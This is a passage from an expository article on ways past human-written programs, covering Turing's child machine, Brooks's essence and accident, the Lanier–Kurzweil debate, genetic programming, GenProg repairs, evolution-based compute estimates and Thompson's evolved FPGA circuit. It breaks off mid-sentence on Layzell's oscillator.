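# Self-improving, evolved and biological computing as ways past the limits of human programming

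## Why human-written programs are seen as a limit

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out, and for nearly all of the history of computing, people have written programs by hand. The work is slow, and large programs are hard to understand. People have proposed ways around both problems for about as long as computers have existed: evolving programs by trial and selection, having machines revise their own code, or computing with other materials, such as living nerve cells.

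Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing estimated how long people would take to write a program for the "imitation game", in which a machine has to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and thought that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work was discarded. Working every day of the year, they would write 1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 billion digits. This roughly matches his guess, a few lines earlier, that playing the game well would take no more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half of his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

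The result depends heavily on that guess, which was uncertain. Estimates of the brain's capacity then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favored the low end and supposed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a small fraction of that capacity. If the program had needed to fill the brain's whole capacity, the same sixty people would have taken about 450 years to write it at the lowest estimate and about 45 million years at the highest. Turing concluded that a quicker method seemed desirable.

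### The child machine

Turing's quicker method was to write a program like a child's mind and teach it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so a programmer might be able to write the mechanism and leave the rest to education. He did not expect the first attempt to produce a good child machine. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare.

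Turing compared the process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes in that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than natural evolution, which depends on chance, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. Langdon lists the paper in his bibliography of genetic programming (evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs) and classes the passage as interactive evolution, in which a person does the selecting.

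Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also expected that machines would, in the near future, observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own programs accordingly. The drawback was that the teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside the pupil, whereas a programmer normally works hard to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step of a calculation.

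A toy problem from the same paper illustrates two terms. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The *search space* is the set of all candidates the search can produce, here 149 whole numbers. The *evaluator* is everything used to run and score a candidate, which here could be a person working by hand. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try.

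The search could instead work more like evolution. Its *fitness function*, which scores each candidate, is the gap between the number and the square of its digit sum, and smaller is better. A *mutation*, which turns one candidate into another, adds or subtracts one. *Selection* keeps whichever candidate scores better. A search that starts at 92 moves to 91, where the gap is 9, and gets stuck. The gap is also 9 at 90 and jumps to 200 at 89, so the search never reaches the answer, 81, which is ten steps from 91. Engineers call such a trap a local optimum. Turing had a related worry that a systematic search might have to cross an enormous block with no solutions, so he preferred to pick candidates at random.

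Even a short program has an unmanageable number of possible forms. Turing wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and a thousand binary digits can be arranged in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, a number 302 digits long. A score also conveys very little information. Turing observed that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

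### Labour, complexity, specification

The objection that the work would take sixty people fifty years is about labour. Later writers raise other objections too, and these tend to get mixed together. This section uses the three names below only to tell the objections apart, and they are not any author's established scheme.

The *limit of labour* is the rate at which people can write working code. For example, a school secretary types the same attendance figures into two systems every morning. She can say exactly what a program would need to do to spare her this, and any competent programmer could write it, but nobody has got round to it.

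The *limit of complexity* is the size and entanglement beyond which people can no longer understand a program or safely change it. For example, a firm might change the overtime rule in its payroll software and find that the pension contributions of part-time staff come out wrong, because a programmer who left years ago made one calculation depend on the other. *Agentic Software* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula. Among n components there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair either interacts or does not, so the number of possible patterns of interaction is 2 raised to the power n(n−1)/2. Three components allow 8 patterns, five allow 1,024, and ten allow about 35 trillion, while the human capacity to reason about them stays roughly the same. These figures are an upper bound, since real systems contain only a few of the possible patterns. The paper also claims that dividing a system into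 modules leaves the basic growth unchanged. This looks too strong, because if designers let each component interact with only a handful of others, the number of connections grows in proportion to n instead of its square.

The *limit of specification* is the inability to state exactly what a program should do, even when we can recognise a good result. Most people can pick the best dozen photographs from a holiday, but hardly anyone could write down the rule they used. Turing gave the example of stopping at red traffic lights and going at green ones, a rule that doesn't cover a fault that shows both together. He agreed that it appears to be impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality.

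More programmers would help the secretary. They would do little for the photographs, and they could easily make the payroll worse.

### Brooks on essence and accident

The best-known argument that faster coding will not solve the problems of software comes from the computer scientist Frederick Brooks. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essence and accident, terms taken from Aristotle. Accidental difficulties come from how software is currently produced and are not inherent in it. They include awkward languages, slow machines and the work of translating an idea into code, such as getting the brackets to match. The essential difficulty is the idea itself, a set of interlocking concepts that must be exactly right in any programming language. Deciding what a part-timer earns for working a public holiday is one example.

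Brooks gave four reasons why the essence stays hard. Software is complex for its size because programmers merge parts that are alike, so a bigger program has more distinct parts. It has to conform to other people's systems, whose quirks follow no law of nature. It keeps changing because successful programs attract new uses and outlive the machines they first ran on. It is also invisible, and no single diagram can show a whole program the way a floor plan shows a building, so programmers need several overlapping ones.

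Brooks reasoned that if a share *a* of all effort is accidental, removing that share multiplies productivity by 1/(1−*a*). Removing half the work, for example, doubles output. A tenfold gain requires nine-tenths of the effort to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that so much accidental effort remained. High-level languages, which let programmers write in something closer to algebra and English than to machine code, had already raised productivity at least fivefold. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

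Brooks (1987) was unimpressed by automatic programming. He quoted his colleague David Parnas, who said the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the ones then available. Parnas argued that in most cases people still had to specify the method of solution, not just the problem. Brooks thought the hardest single part of the work was deciding precisely what to build, and that no client, even with an engineer's help, could specify a modern software product completely before trying some versions of it. His remedy was to grow software, as nature grows a brain. People would first get a program running that did nothing useful, then fill in its parts one at a time.

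Writers on AI-generated code have returned to his distinction. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) accepts that language models make implementation easier, but argues that people still do most of the work of understanding the problem, setting requirements, designing the architecture and validating the result. It adds that checking and maintaining generated code may offset part of the saving. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) takes much the same view, treating code generation as a quicker way to get candidate programs that someone must still look after.

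Both passages rely on Brooks's categories, and neither includes a measurement of how much of the essential work a machine can do. The categories are also flexible. A model that drafts requirements is doing work that Brooks called essential, but one could always rescue his thesis by reclassifying that work as accidental afterwards. Making code easier to produce also makes prototypes easier to build, and Brooks counted prototyping among the few promising attacks on the essence. His argument is therefore strong against the view that typing speed was the problem, but much weaker as a proof that the essential work will always need people.

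### Lanier and Kurzweil

Brooks wrote as an engineer with projects to deliver, but by 2000 the debate had widened to include the future of humanity. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) attacked a belief then common among technologists, that ever-faster hardware would bring superintelligent machines by about 2020. He pointed out that someone would have to write the software to start that process, and that humans had given no evidence that they could.

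Hardware speed at a given cost was doubling about every year and a half, but software was not keeping up, which Lanier called the "Great Shame" of computer science. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index his files, and now a far more powerful one needed all night. He gave several explanations. Many procedures take much more than twice as long on twice the data. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. Old code had accumulated, and hurried programmers had left problems for their successors. He thought the underlying problem was that software is brittle and fails outright instead of adapting.

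Lanier then asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or whether the difficulty is intrinsic to software. He wrote that, if anyone took the superintelligence scenarios seriously, this was the most important question about the future of mankind. It matters just as much for proposals to take programming away from people. If human error is to blame, a better programmer of any kind would help, but if the difficulty is intrinsic, machines would face it too. Lanier tentatively favoured the view that it is intrinsic, by analogy with nature, which seems to have a software crisis of its own. Evolution has always been very slow, and whatever changes fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to a new drug but would still take a very long time to become owls.

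The remaining hope was that software might evolve itself. Lanier enjoyed taking part in this research, but after more than a decade of work worldwide he saw isolated successes but nothing that improved software in general. He thought evolution was brilliant at optimising but bad at strategy, since it produced fins and paws but not the wheel, and he would not count on it to write code.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) answered him in *One Half of an Argument*. He said that complex software need not be brittle, citing the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care. He also argued that computers had become much better to use. In 1985, speech recognition software with a vocabulary of a thousand words cost $5,000, while by 2001 software that recognized a hundred thousand words more accurately cost $50. Programmers had become more productive too. Teams of three or four at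 his company did in a few months what a dozen or more people had needed a year or more to do 25 years before. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year.

These replies only partly answer Lanier. The aircraft example shows that people can make dependable software, but Lanier's complaint was about software that is both reliable and easy to modify, and in the sentence after the one Kurzweil quotes, he allows that we can approximate it at great expense. The six-year doubling is one man's estimate from his own career. Kurzweil also concedes that software improves more slowly than hardware, since at his rates twelve years multiply software productivity by four and processor price-performance by about four thousand. Lanier (2000) had already made this point in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, a follow-up that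 Kurzweil was also answering. He agreed that computers were getting bigger and faster but denied that computer science must therefore improve at the same pace.

Kurzweil's better argument concerned where the complexity of an intelligent program has to come from. He planned to reverse-engineer the brain region by region and combine the findings with what he called self-organising methods, such as neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, rather than have people write the program piece by piece. These methods can produce subtle behaviour that their designer did not predict, without the brittleness of explicit logical rules. He did not expect one huge genetic algorithm to produce the program, because he agreed with Lanier that it would get stuck in a local optimum. By his count, the genome without its repetitions holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, and the wiring of the brain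 holds about a million times as much. A short set of instructions plus exposure to the world produces the rest. Turing expressed the same idea with his notebook of blank pages.

Kurzweil's self-organising methods have so far mattered more than his maps of the brain. A *neural network* is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Training* sets them automatically. The network processes an example, and a procedure measures how far the output is from the desired one, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is repeated many times. People write the procedure and gather the examples, but they don't write the weights. Training gets round the limit of specification for the holiday photographs, because examples of good and bad pictures can stand in for the rule. It doesn't help the engineer understand how the trained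 network works, which leaves them in the position of Turing's teacher.

A *foundation model* is a very large network of this kind, usually a language model, trained on a large and varied body of data, that other software uses for many purposes. Researchers compare such systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method.

Proposals for moving beyond human programming differ mainly in what they leave for people to write. Genetic programming and related methods evolve the program, while people supply the search space and the fitness function. Other researchers let machines tune programs that people have already written or choose the design of neural networks. The most ambitious proposals have machines rewrite the code that does the improving, the step behind the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. A smaller group would change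 the physical substrate, computing with cultured neurons or DNA instead of silicon.

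## Evolving programs by mutation and selection

With genetic programming, people no longer write the program themselves, but they still have to decide what a program may contain and how to score it. Whether the method succeeds depends mostly on those two decisions.

### How genetic programming works

Pasting a random stretch of one program's text into another usually causes a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. Genetic programming avoids this by treating programs as trees, as Koza and Poli explain in their introduction to the method. In the tree for x + 1, the plus sign is at the top, with x and 1 below it. The tree for (x × x) − x has a minus sign at the top, a small multiplication tree on the left and x on the right. Every branch is a small program that returns a number, so any branch can replace any other and the new tree will still run.

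*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a tutorial, lists five choices that people make before a run, which it calls preparatory steps. They choose the leaves of the trees (such as x and 1), the operations that join them, the fitness function, settings such as the population size, and the rule for stopping. The first two choices fix the search space. For example, if the leaves are x and 1 and the only operations are addition and subtraction, no tree can compute x².

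The computer then does the following:

1. It builds a population of random trees.
2. It runs every tree on the test data and records a score.
3. It picks parents, favouring those with good scores. A common way is to draw a few programs at random and keep the best of them, so that a mediocre program still has some chance.
4. It makes new programs. *Crossover* swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of the other. Mutation replaces a random branch or symbol with a new one. Some parents go through unchanged.
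5. It puts the new programs in place of the old ones and returns to step 2, until a program scores well enough or time runs out.

The usual first exercise is symbolic regression, finding a formula that fits some data. *Symbolic Regression Problem*, a tutorial for the DEAP programming library, uses x⁴ + x³ + x² + x as the target formula. A smaller case is easier to score by hand. Suppose the data come from x² + x at four points, and the fitness function adds up the four errors, ignoring their signs, so that a perfect score is zero.

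| x | Target | Parent A: x + 1 | Parent B: (x × x) − x | First child: x + (x × x) | Second child: 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 12 | −2 |
| Total error | | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |

Both parents have an error of 12. Crossover swaps the 1 in parent A with the branch x × x in parent B. The first child is the right formula, and the second has twice the error of either parent.

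This was lucky, because parent A has three places to cut and parent B has five, and only one of the fifteen combinations produces the answer. Mutation could also have found it, by changing the minus sign in parent B to a plus. Changing the multiplication sign to a minus instead would have produced −x, with an error of 26. The worked example in Imperial College London's *Symbolic Regression of A Quadratic Polynomial* has a population of four, but real runs make up for bad luck by using populations of thousands.

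A program can also get a perfect score and still be wrong, because the fitness function tests only the points someone chose to include. The formula x² + x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits all four points exactly, since the extra term is zero at each of them, but at x = 4 it returns 44 instead of 20.

### Friedberg's learning machine

The first serious attempt to have a computer improve programs by trial and error predates this machinery. In January 1958 The Harvard Crimson reported on tests that R. M. Friedberg had run the previous summer on an IBM 704 at the company's research centre in Poughkeepsie. He ran them because he thought tasks such as translation were hard to specify. He argued that people must either make such an activity so exact a science that they can spell it out for a machine, or build a machine that can act "without being told precisely how".

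Friedberg simulated a simple imaginary computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". He wrote that the learning procedure tried many programs and, for each location in the program, chose the possible instruction most often associated with success. He reported limited success. The machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial, on one of the simplest tasks he could think of. In a second instalment of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared the machine with others that lacked the scoring mechanism and found that grading individual instructions could help learning.

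Part of the trouble is that an instruction gets credit only when the whole program works, so a good instruction in a bad program looks like a bad one. Larger tasks make this much worse. Suppose one task takes 300,000 tries, and a larger task consists of two such tasks and succeeds only when both come out right. The larger task would take 300,000 times 300,000 tries, or 90 billion. If the teacher could mark the two halves separately, it would take only 600,000.

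### Two problems with a hundred bits

Mathematicians who study evolutionary search use a problem simple enough to work out exactly. The search has to find a particular string of 100 binary digits using only the scores of its guesses.

In the easy version, the score is the number of correct digits. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps a single candidate. It makes a copy, flipping each digit with probability 1/100, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. Suppose k digits are wrong. The chance of flipping one particular wrong digit and no others is (1/100) × (99/100)⁹⁹, which is close to 1/(100e), where e is about 2.718. Flipping any of the k wrong digits improves the score, so the chance of progress is about k/(100e) and the average wait is about 100e/k copies. A random start has about 50 wrong digits, and the waits from k = 50 down to k = 1 add up to about 1,220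 evaluations. For a string of n digits, the usual approximation is e·n·ln n, or about 1,250 when n is 100.

In the hard version, only the complete answer scores anything, so a wrong string's score doesn't show how close it is. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A search that never repeats itself will try half of them on average, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion tries a second.

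The two versions have the same strings and the same answer, and differ only in scoring. In an intermediate case, the 100 digits are divided into ten blocks of ten, and the score goes up whenever a whole block is right. A search that takes the blocks one at a time then needs at most 10 × 1,024 tries. Programmers get a similar benefit from testing the parts of a program separately.

Evolving programs is often hard because a nearly correct program can fail almost every test. For example, a sorting program whose only error is a reversed comparison is one symbol away from working, but it puts every list in reverse order. Representing programs as trees prevents syntax errors but doesn't solve this problem.

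A score can also lead the search away from the answer, which researchers call *deceptive* fitness. Suppose the score is the number of wrong digits, except that the complete answer scores 101. The algorithm will climb steadily to the string in which every digit is wrong. To improve from there, it has to flip all 100 digits at once, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Random guessing would be far more likely to find the answer. A robot in a maze has the same problem if its score is the straight-line distance to the exit, because the best-scoring route may lead into a dead end right beside the exit.

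No algorithm can do well on all of these scoring schemes. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997, in a result known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*. If every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates has equal weight, any two search methods that never revisit a candidate perform equally well on average. This is because the scores seen so far then carry no information about the candidates not yet tried, so it makes no difference which one the search tries next.

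Evolutionary search can still beat guessing on real problems, though people sometimes take the theorem to mean otherwise. Nearly all of the assignments that the theorem averages over are patternless lists of scores that nobody could write down, let alone want to optimise. Real problems usually have some structure, such as similar candidates tending to get similar scores, and a method that exploits this structure does better than guessing. The theorem rules out a method that does well without matching the problem's structure. People provide much of that match when they choose the representation and the score.

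### Hillis's sorting networks

One of the best demonstrations of this is Hillis (1990), *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. The problem was to find the shortest possible sorting network for 16 numbers. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which specifies two positions to compare and swap if they are out of order. In 1962 the best known network had 65 comparisons, and its discoverers conjectured that no one could improve on it. Others found networks with 63 comparisons in 1964, and with 62 and then 60 in 1969.

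Hillis searched among short networks and scored each by the share of test inputs it sorted correctly. He did this rather than shorten working networks because almost any mutation breaks a working network. The score gives credit to networks that are partly correct, which brings the problem closer to the easy version of the 100 bits.

His population of 65,536 networks ran for up to 5,000 generations, for a total of up to about 330 million candidates. He supplied the first 32 comparisons because most of the best known networks begin with the same ones. Each comparison can use any of 120 pairs of positions, so the remaining 28 comparisons of a 60-comparison network can be chosen in about 10⁵⁸ ways. The best result had 65 comparisons, matching the 1962 record.

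Hillis saw two problems. The population settled on a few decent designs, each a local optimum. The tests also became too easy after a few generations. Nearly every network passed most of them, so they no longer distinguished good networks from very good ones.

He dealt with both by evolving the tests too, as a second population of "parasites" that each consisted of 10 to 20 test inputs. A network scored by passing the tests next to it, and a parasite scored by making its network fail. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it spread, and the popular design lost its advantage. Runs with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands and produced a network with 61 comparisons.

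The 61-comparison network is one comparison longer than the human record, and Hillis had helped the search. People supplied more than half of the comparisons in a 60-comparison network. His encoding also allowed no fewer than 60, so the search could equal the record but not beat it. I would still count the result as a success for the parasites, because the only large change between the 65-comparison and 61-comparison results was in the evaluator. Parasites can supply new tests for sorting because the right answer to any test is already known. They could not do the same for choosing the dozen best holiday photographs, where there is no agreed right answer.

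### Koza's human-competitive results

John Koza did more than anyone to turn the idea into a field. He extended John Holland's genetic algorithm, which bred fixed-length strings, to whole programs, and published a book on the method in 1992. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) counted 76 results he considered as good as human work, in fields from antennas and lenses to quantum algorithms and software repair.

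One successful run evolved a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. The trees in this case were instructions for growing a circuit from a single piece of wire. The best circuit in the first, random generation had one capacitor connecting the signal to ground. It filtered poorly, but selection could improve on it because a half-built filter still works a little, unlike a half-built payroll program. The run ended with a ladder of seven rungs that infringed a patent granted to George Campbell in 1917.

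"Human-competitive" is a broad term. Koza lists eight criteria, and a result has to meet only one. Some are demanding, such as improving on the latest human solution to a long-standing problem. Another is that a program hold its own in a competition, and his list of results includes a football-playing program that finished mid-table among 34 human-written ones. Of the 31 results that involve patents, 29 reproduced or infringed an already patented invention. The other two, improved designs and tuning rules for industrial controllers, were new.

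The reproductions are more impressive than they sound, because the search found its own designs. Koza's group gave it the specifications of six recently patented circuits and six patented lens systems. In each group, only one of the six results infringed the original patent, and the other five met the specification in a different way. Koza's explanation is that a patent describes one solution among many, and the search is not biased toward the one a person found.

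Koza also argued that results improve with computing power. Between 1987 and 2002 his group used five computer systems, the last 13,900 times as fast as the first, which produced 0, 2, 12, 2 and 12 human-competitive results respectively. The two new inventions came from a run of almost 29 days on 1,000 Pentium II processors. The results do trend upward, but this is weaker evidence than Koza suggests. His group also gained fifteen years of experience in that time, and the fourth machine was seven times as fast as the third but produced a sixth as many results. The list also omits the number of failed attempts.

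His advice on where to use the method is more useful. He recommends it for problems that people have no idea how to program a solution to, but that have a clear objective, a good simulator to measure candidates, and room for an approximate answer. Designing filters and lenses meets these conditions, but calculating pension contributions doesn't, because staff would complain if the amounts were only approximately correct.

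In long runs, the trees keep growing while their scores barely improve, a problem known as *bloat*. Much of the new material does nothing, like a large branch multiplied by x − x. Useless code spreads because it makes random cuts less likely to damage working code. If all ten symbols of a program matter, every cut hits something important. With ninety idle symbols added, about nine cuts in ten do no harm, so the padded program has more children that work as well as it does. Many more long programs than short ones also produce any given behaviour, so a search that drifts will move towards longer programs. Researchers limit the size of trees or deduct points for it. Without such measures, each evaluation becomes slower, and the final program is harder to understand than one a person would have written.

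### Repairing programs that people wrote

*Genetic improvement* searches for useful changes to an existing program, so it keeps the work programmers have already done, which starting from random trees would discard. Its best-known system is GenProg, which looks for bug fixes. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, tested GenProg on 105 bugs in eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines of code.

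A candidate in GenProg is a short list of edits. Each edit deletes a statement, inserts one, or replaces one with another. The fitness function applies the edits and runs the program's tests. Some of these tests originally fail because of the bug being repaired, and the rest check that everything else still works. Passing an originally failing test earns twice as many points as passing one of the others. To save time, GenProg first scores each candidate on all the originally failing tests and a random tenth of the others, then runs the full set only on the most promising candidates. Crossover joins the edit lists of two parents and then drops each edit with probability one half.

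Each bug had ten trials, each with a population of 40 and at most ten generations, for a total of up to roughly 4,000 candidates. That is a tiny number for programs of this size, but it was enough because Le Goues and her co-workers had made the search space small. GenProg edits only statements that the tests run, and it is ten times as likely to pick one that only the failing tests run. It inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably remembered it in another. It also copies only statements whose variables exist at the destination. In earlier work without this last rule, 32 per cent of candidates did not compile, compared with less than 10 per cent on the 105 bugs.

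GenProg produced patches that passed all the tests for 55 of the bugs. The experiment cost $403 in rented computing at 2011 prices, or $7.32 per successful repair, including the cost of failed attempts. Later changes to GenProg's operators and scoring raised the count to 60. Of the original 55 repairs, 45 were in two programs, the PHP language and an image library. GenProg repaired only 10 of the 37 bugs in the other six programs. It also did slightly worse on bugs that human programmers had fixed by changing many files.

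One repair concerned how Python reads the year "70". The human programmer deleted 17 lines of special handling, along with a table and a setting that only those lines used. GenProg deleted only the 17 lines. The program works, but the next person to read it will wonder what the leftover table and setting are for, and tests don't measure that kind of confusion.

The price of $7.32 does not include the work of writing a test that exposes the bug and checking the patch afterwards. The checking matters a great deal because a patch can pass the tests without fixing the bug, as a later re-examination found many of GenProg's patches did. GenProg can save labour on small, local mistakes, but it does much less to overcome the limit of complexity because it tends to miss bugs that spread across a program.

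### Could evolution produce intelligence by brute force?

All of these searches are tiny compared with the one that produced human beings. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two forms of this argument. The first is that the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could repeat the process by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers. Both assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.

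Our own existence is poor evidence for that assumption. We would find that evolution had produced intelligence on our planet whether it does so on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because only intelligent beings can ask the question. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

How serious this problem is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, one's existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. There would be more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so this assumption favours that view almost before anyone considers the fossil evidence, which some philosophers find hard to accept. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. This doesn't automatically favour the view that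 intelligence evolves easily, so the question has to be settled by evidence from the history of life.

Intelligent animals such as octopuses are useful evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because people would be here to study them whether or not they had turned out intelligent. In slides published by the research institute MIRI, Shulman points out that octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from something like a flatworm and became fairly intelligent along separate lines. Perhaps, then, intelligence evolves easily once there are nervous systems. But the hard step may instead lie between crows and humans, or the flatworm's nervous system may have happened to be easy to extend. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be very hard to evolve, but not the general possibility. They think it should still make us somewhat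 more confident that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

Even if evolution had no special luck, repeating it would take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons at any one time, and they allow 10²⁵ for all animals. They calculate that simulating these neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each neuron has to be. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. The lower estimate looks about a thousand times too low, because their simplest neuron model needs about one operation per second, and running 10²⁵ of them a billion times faster than life would take 10³⁴.

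An engineer could avoid much of the computation needed to simulate evolution. Much of natural selection acted on immune systems and other traits unrelated to intelligence, and the same lethal mutations occurred repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom say they don't know whether avoiding such waste would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). One of her six reference points for the computation needed to train a transformative AI system is the "evolution anchor", which the research organisation Epoch AI defines as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds (some 300 million years) by about 10²⁵ operations per second across all animals to get 10⁴¹ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt re-examined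 the figure in 2023 as part of a mentorship programme. They put the upper bound at 2 × 10⁴⁰ and warned that some of the inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

Public estimates put the largest AI training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times that. A later run a hundred times the size would still fall short by a factor of about two trillion.

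Cotra treats 10⁴¹ as an upper bound, on the view that engineers should need far less computation than evolution did. The bound is less secure than it looks because it counts only the computation in animals' brains and leaves out their environment, which evolution did not have to compute but a simulation would. It also covers only one planet, where the search succeeded. If only one in a million planets with life gets that far, a fair estimate of the computation needed is a million times higher.

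Today's language models do many things that once required a person, using a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ operations, so repeating evolution is not the only way to get capable machines. But these models still benefit from evolution, because they are trained largely on text written by people, whose abilities evolved.

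## Circuits shaped by evolution

A sorting network or a bug fix works the same way on any computer, because engineers build computers so that the quirks of individual transistors don't affect the result. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary search in which those quirks could matter. He ran each candidate circuit on a real chip and scored it by measuring what the chip did.

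### Telling two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small logic cells that a user can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours, pass signals across itself, or do both. The settings for the hundred cells took 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible circuits to search.

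The input was a square wave, a signal that jumps back and forth between two voltages, at either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at zero for the other. A circuit with a clock can easily tell the tones apart by counting ticks between jumps, but Thompson provided no clock and no timing components outside the chip. A cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

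The search started with 50 random strings of digits. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. Each circuit's score was the size of the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. Each new generation kept the best circuit and filled the other 49 places with offspring averaging 2.7 mutated digits each.

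Thompson needed more than one attempt to find a workable score. Earlier versions checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1, and they failed because slight improvements didn't raise the score. Using average voltage fixed this, but it also gave a small positive score to circuits that merely copied the input to the output. These circuits were a local optimum that the search couldn't leave, so Thompson reweighted the two tones to make a plain copy score zero.

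The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 1,100 the output stayed almost steady for the slow tone but still copied the fast one. By generation 1,400 the output was instead a strange waveform, mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. At generation 3,500 it looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100.

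Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests of five seconds each. That adds up to about two weeks, consistent with the two to three weeks he reports. He was busy with another project at the time and writes that the run "consumed no human time", although building the test equipment and finding a score that worked took some.

### Cells that weren't connected to the output

Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, fixed the output of each at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked as well. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no path to the output through wires or logic, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. One cell's output was not connected to anything, but fixing it degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power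 supply or through electromagnetic fields.

This was possible because a logic gate is a small group of transistors. It amplifies so strongly that its output normally settles at one of two voltages, which engineers treat as 0 and 1. They also ban arrangements that would break this simplification, such as loops with no clock to control them. Thompson points out that designing a circuit on paper without such rules would mean solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers therefore divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and build the design in layers.

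Engineers use these restrictions to cope with the limit of complexity, but the restrictions rule out most of what a chip can physically do. A search that measures the chip's output doesn't need a model of the chip, so any physical effect that raises the score can spread through the population, including effects that designers deliberately leave out of their models.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out part of how the circuit operates. The unconnected cells lie beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and they seem to adjust the delays slightly. The core of the timing mechanism is still unexplained. The input stays high for 500 microseconds with the slow tone and 50 with the fast one, and during that time the whole circuit appears to be inactive. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input's fall, the output takes the correct value for that pulse length. Neither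 a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell mention one possibility, that an unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip stores a little charge.

The search therefore got past the limit of complexity only in that it produced a working circuit nobody could have designed. Two specialists could not fully explain 32 of its cells, and an engineer who wanted to change the circuit would probably have to evolve it again.

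### An oscillator that became a radio

Layzell tried a different task on a board of ten transistors joined by programmable switches. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, running at 25,000 cycles a second. Designers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but he provided none. Ten of his twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone would have given the search nothing to work with. Layzell therefore rewarded any output, even noise, for its strength. For frequencies above 60 cycles a second, the score was

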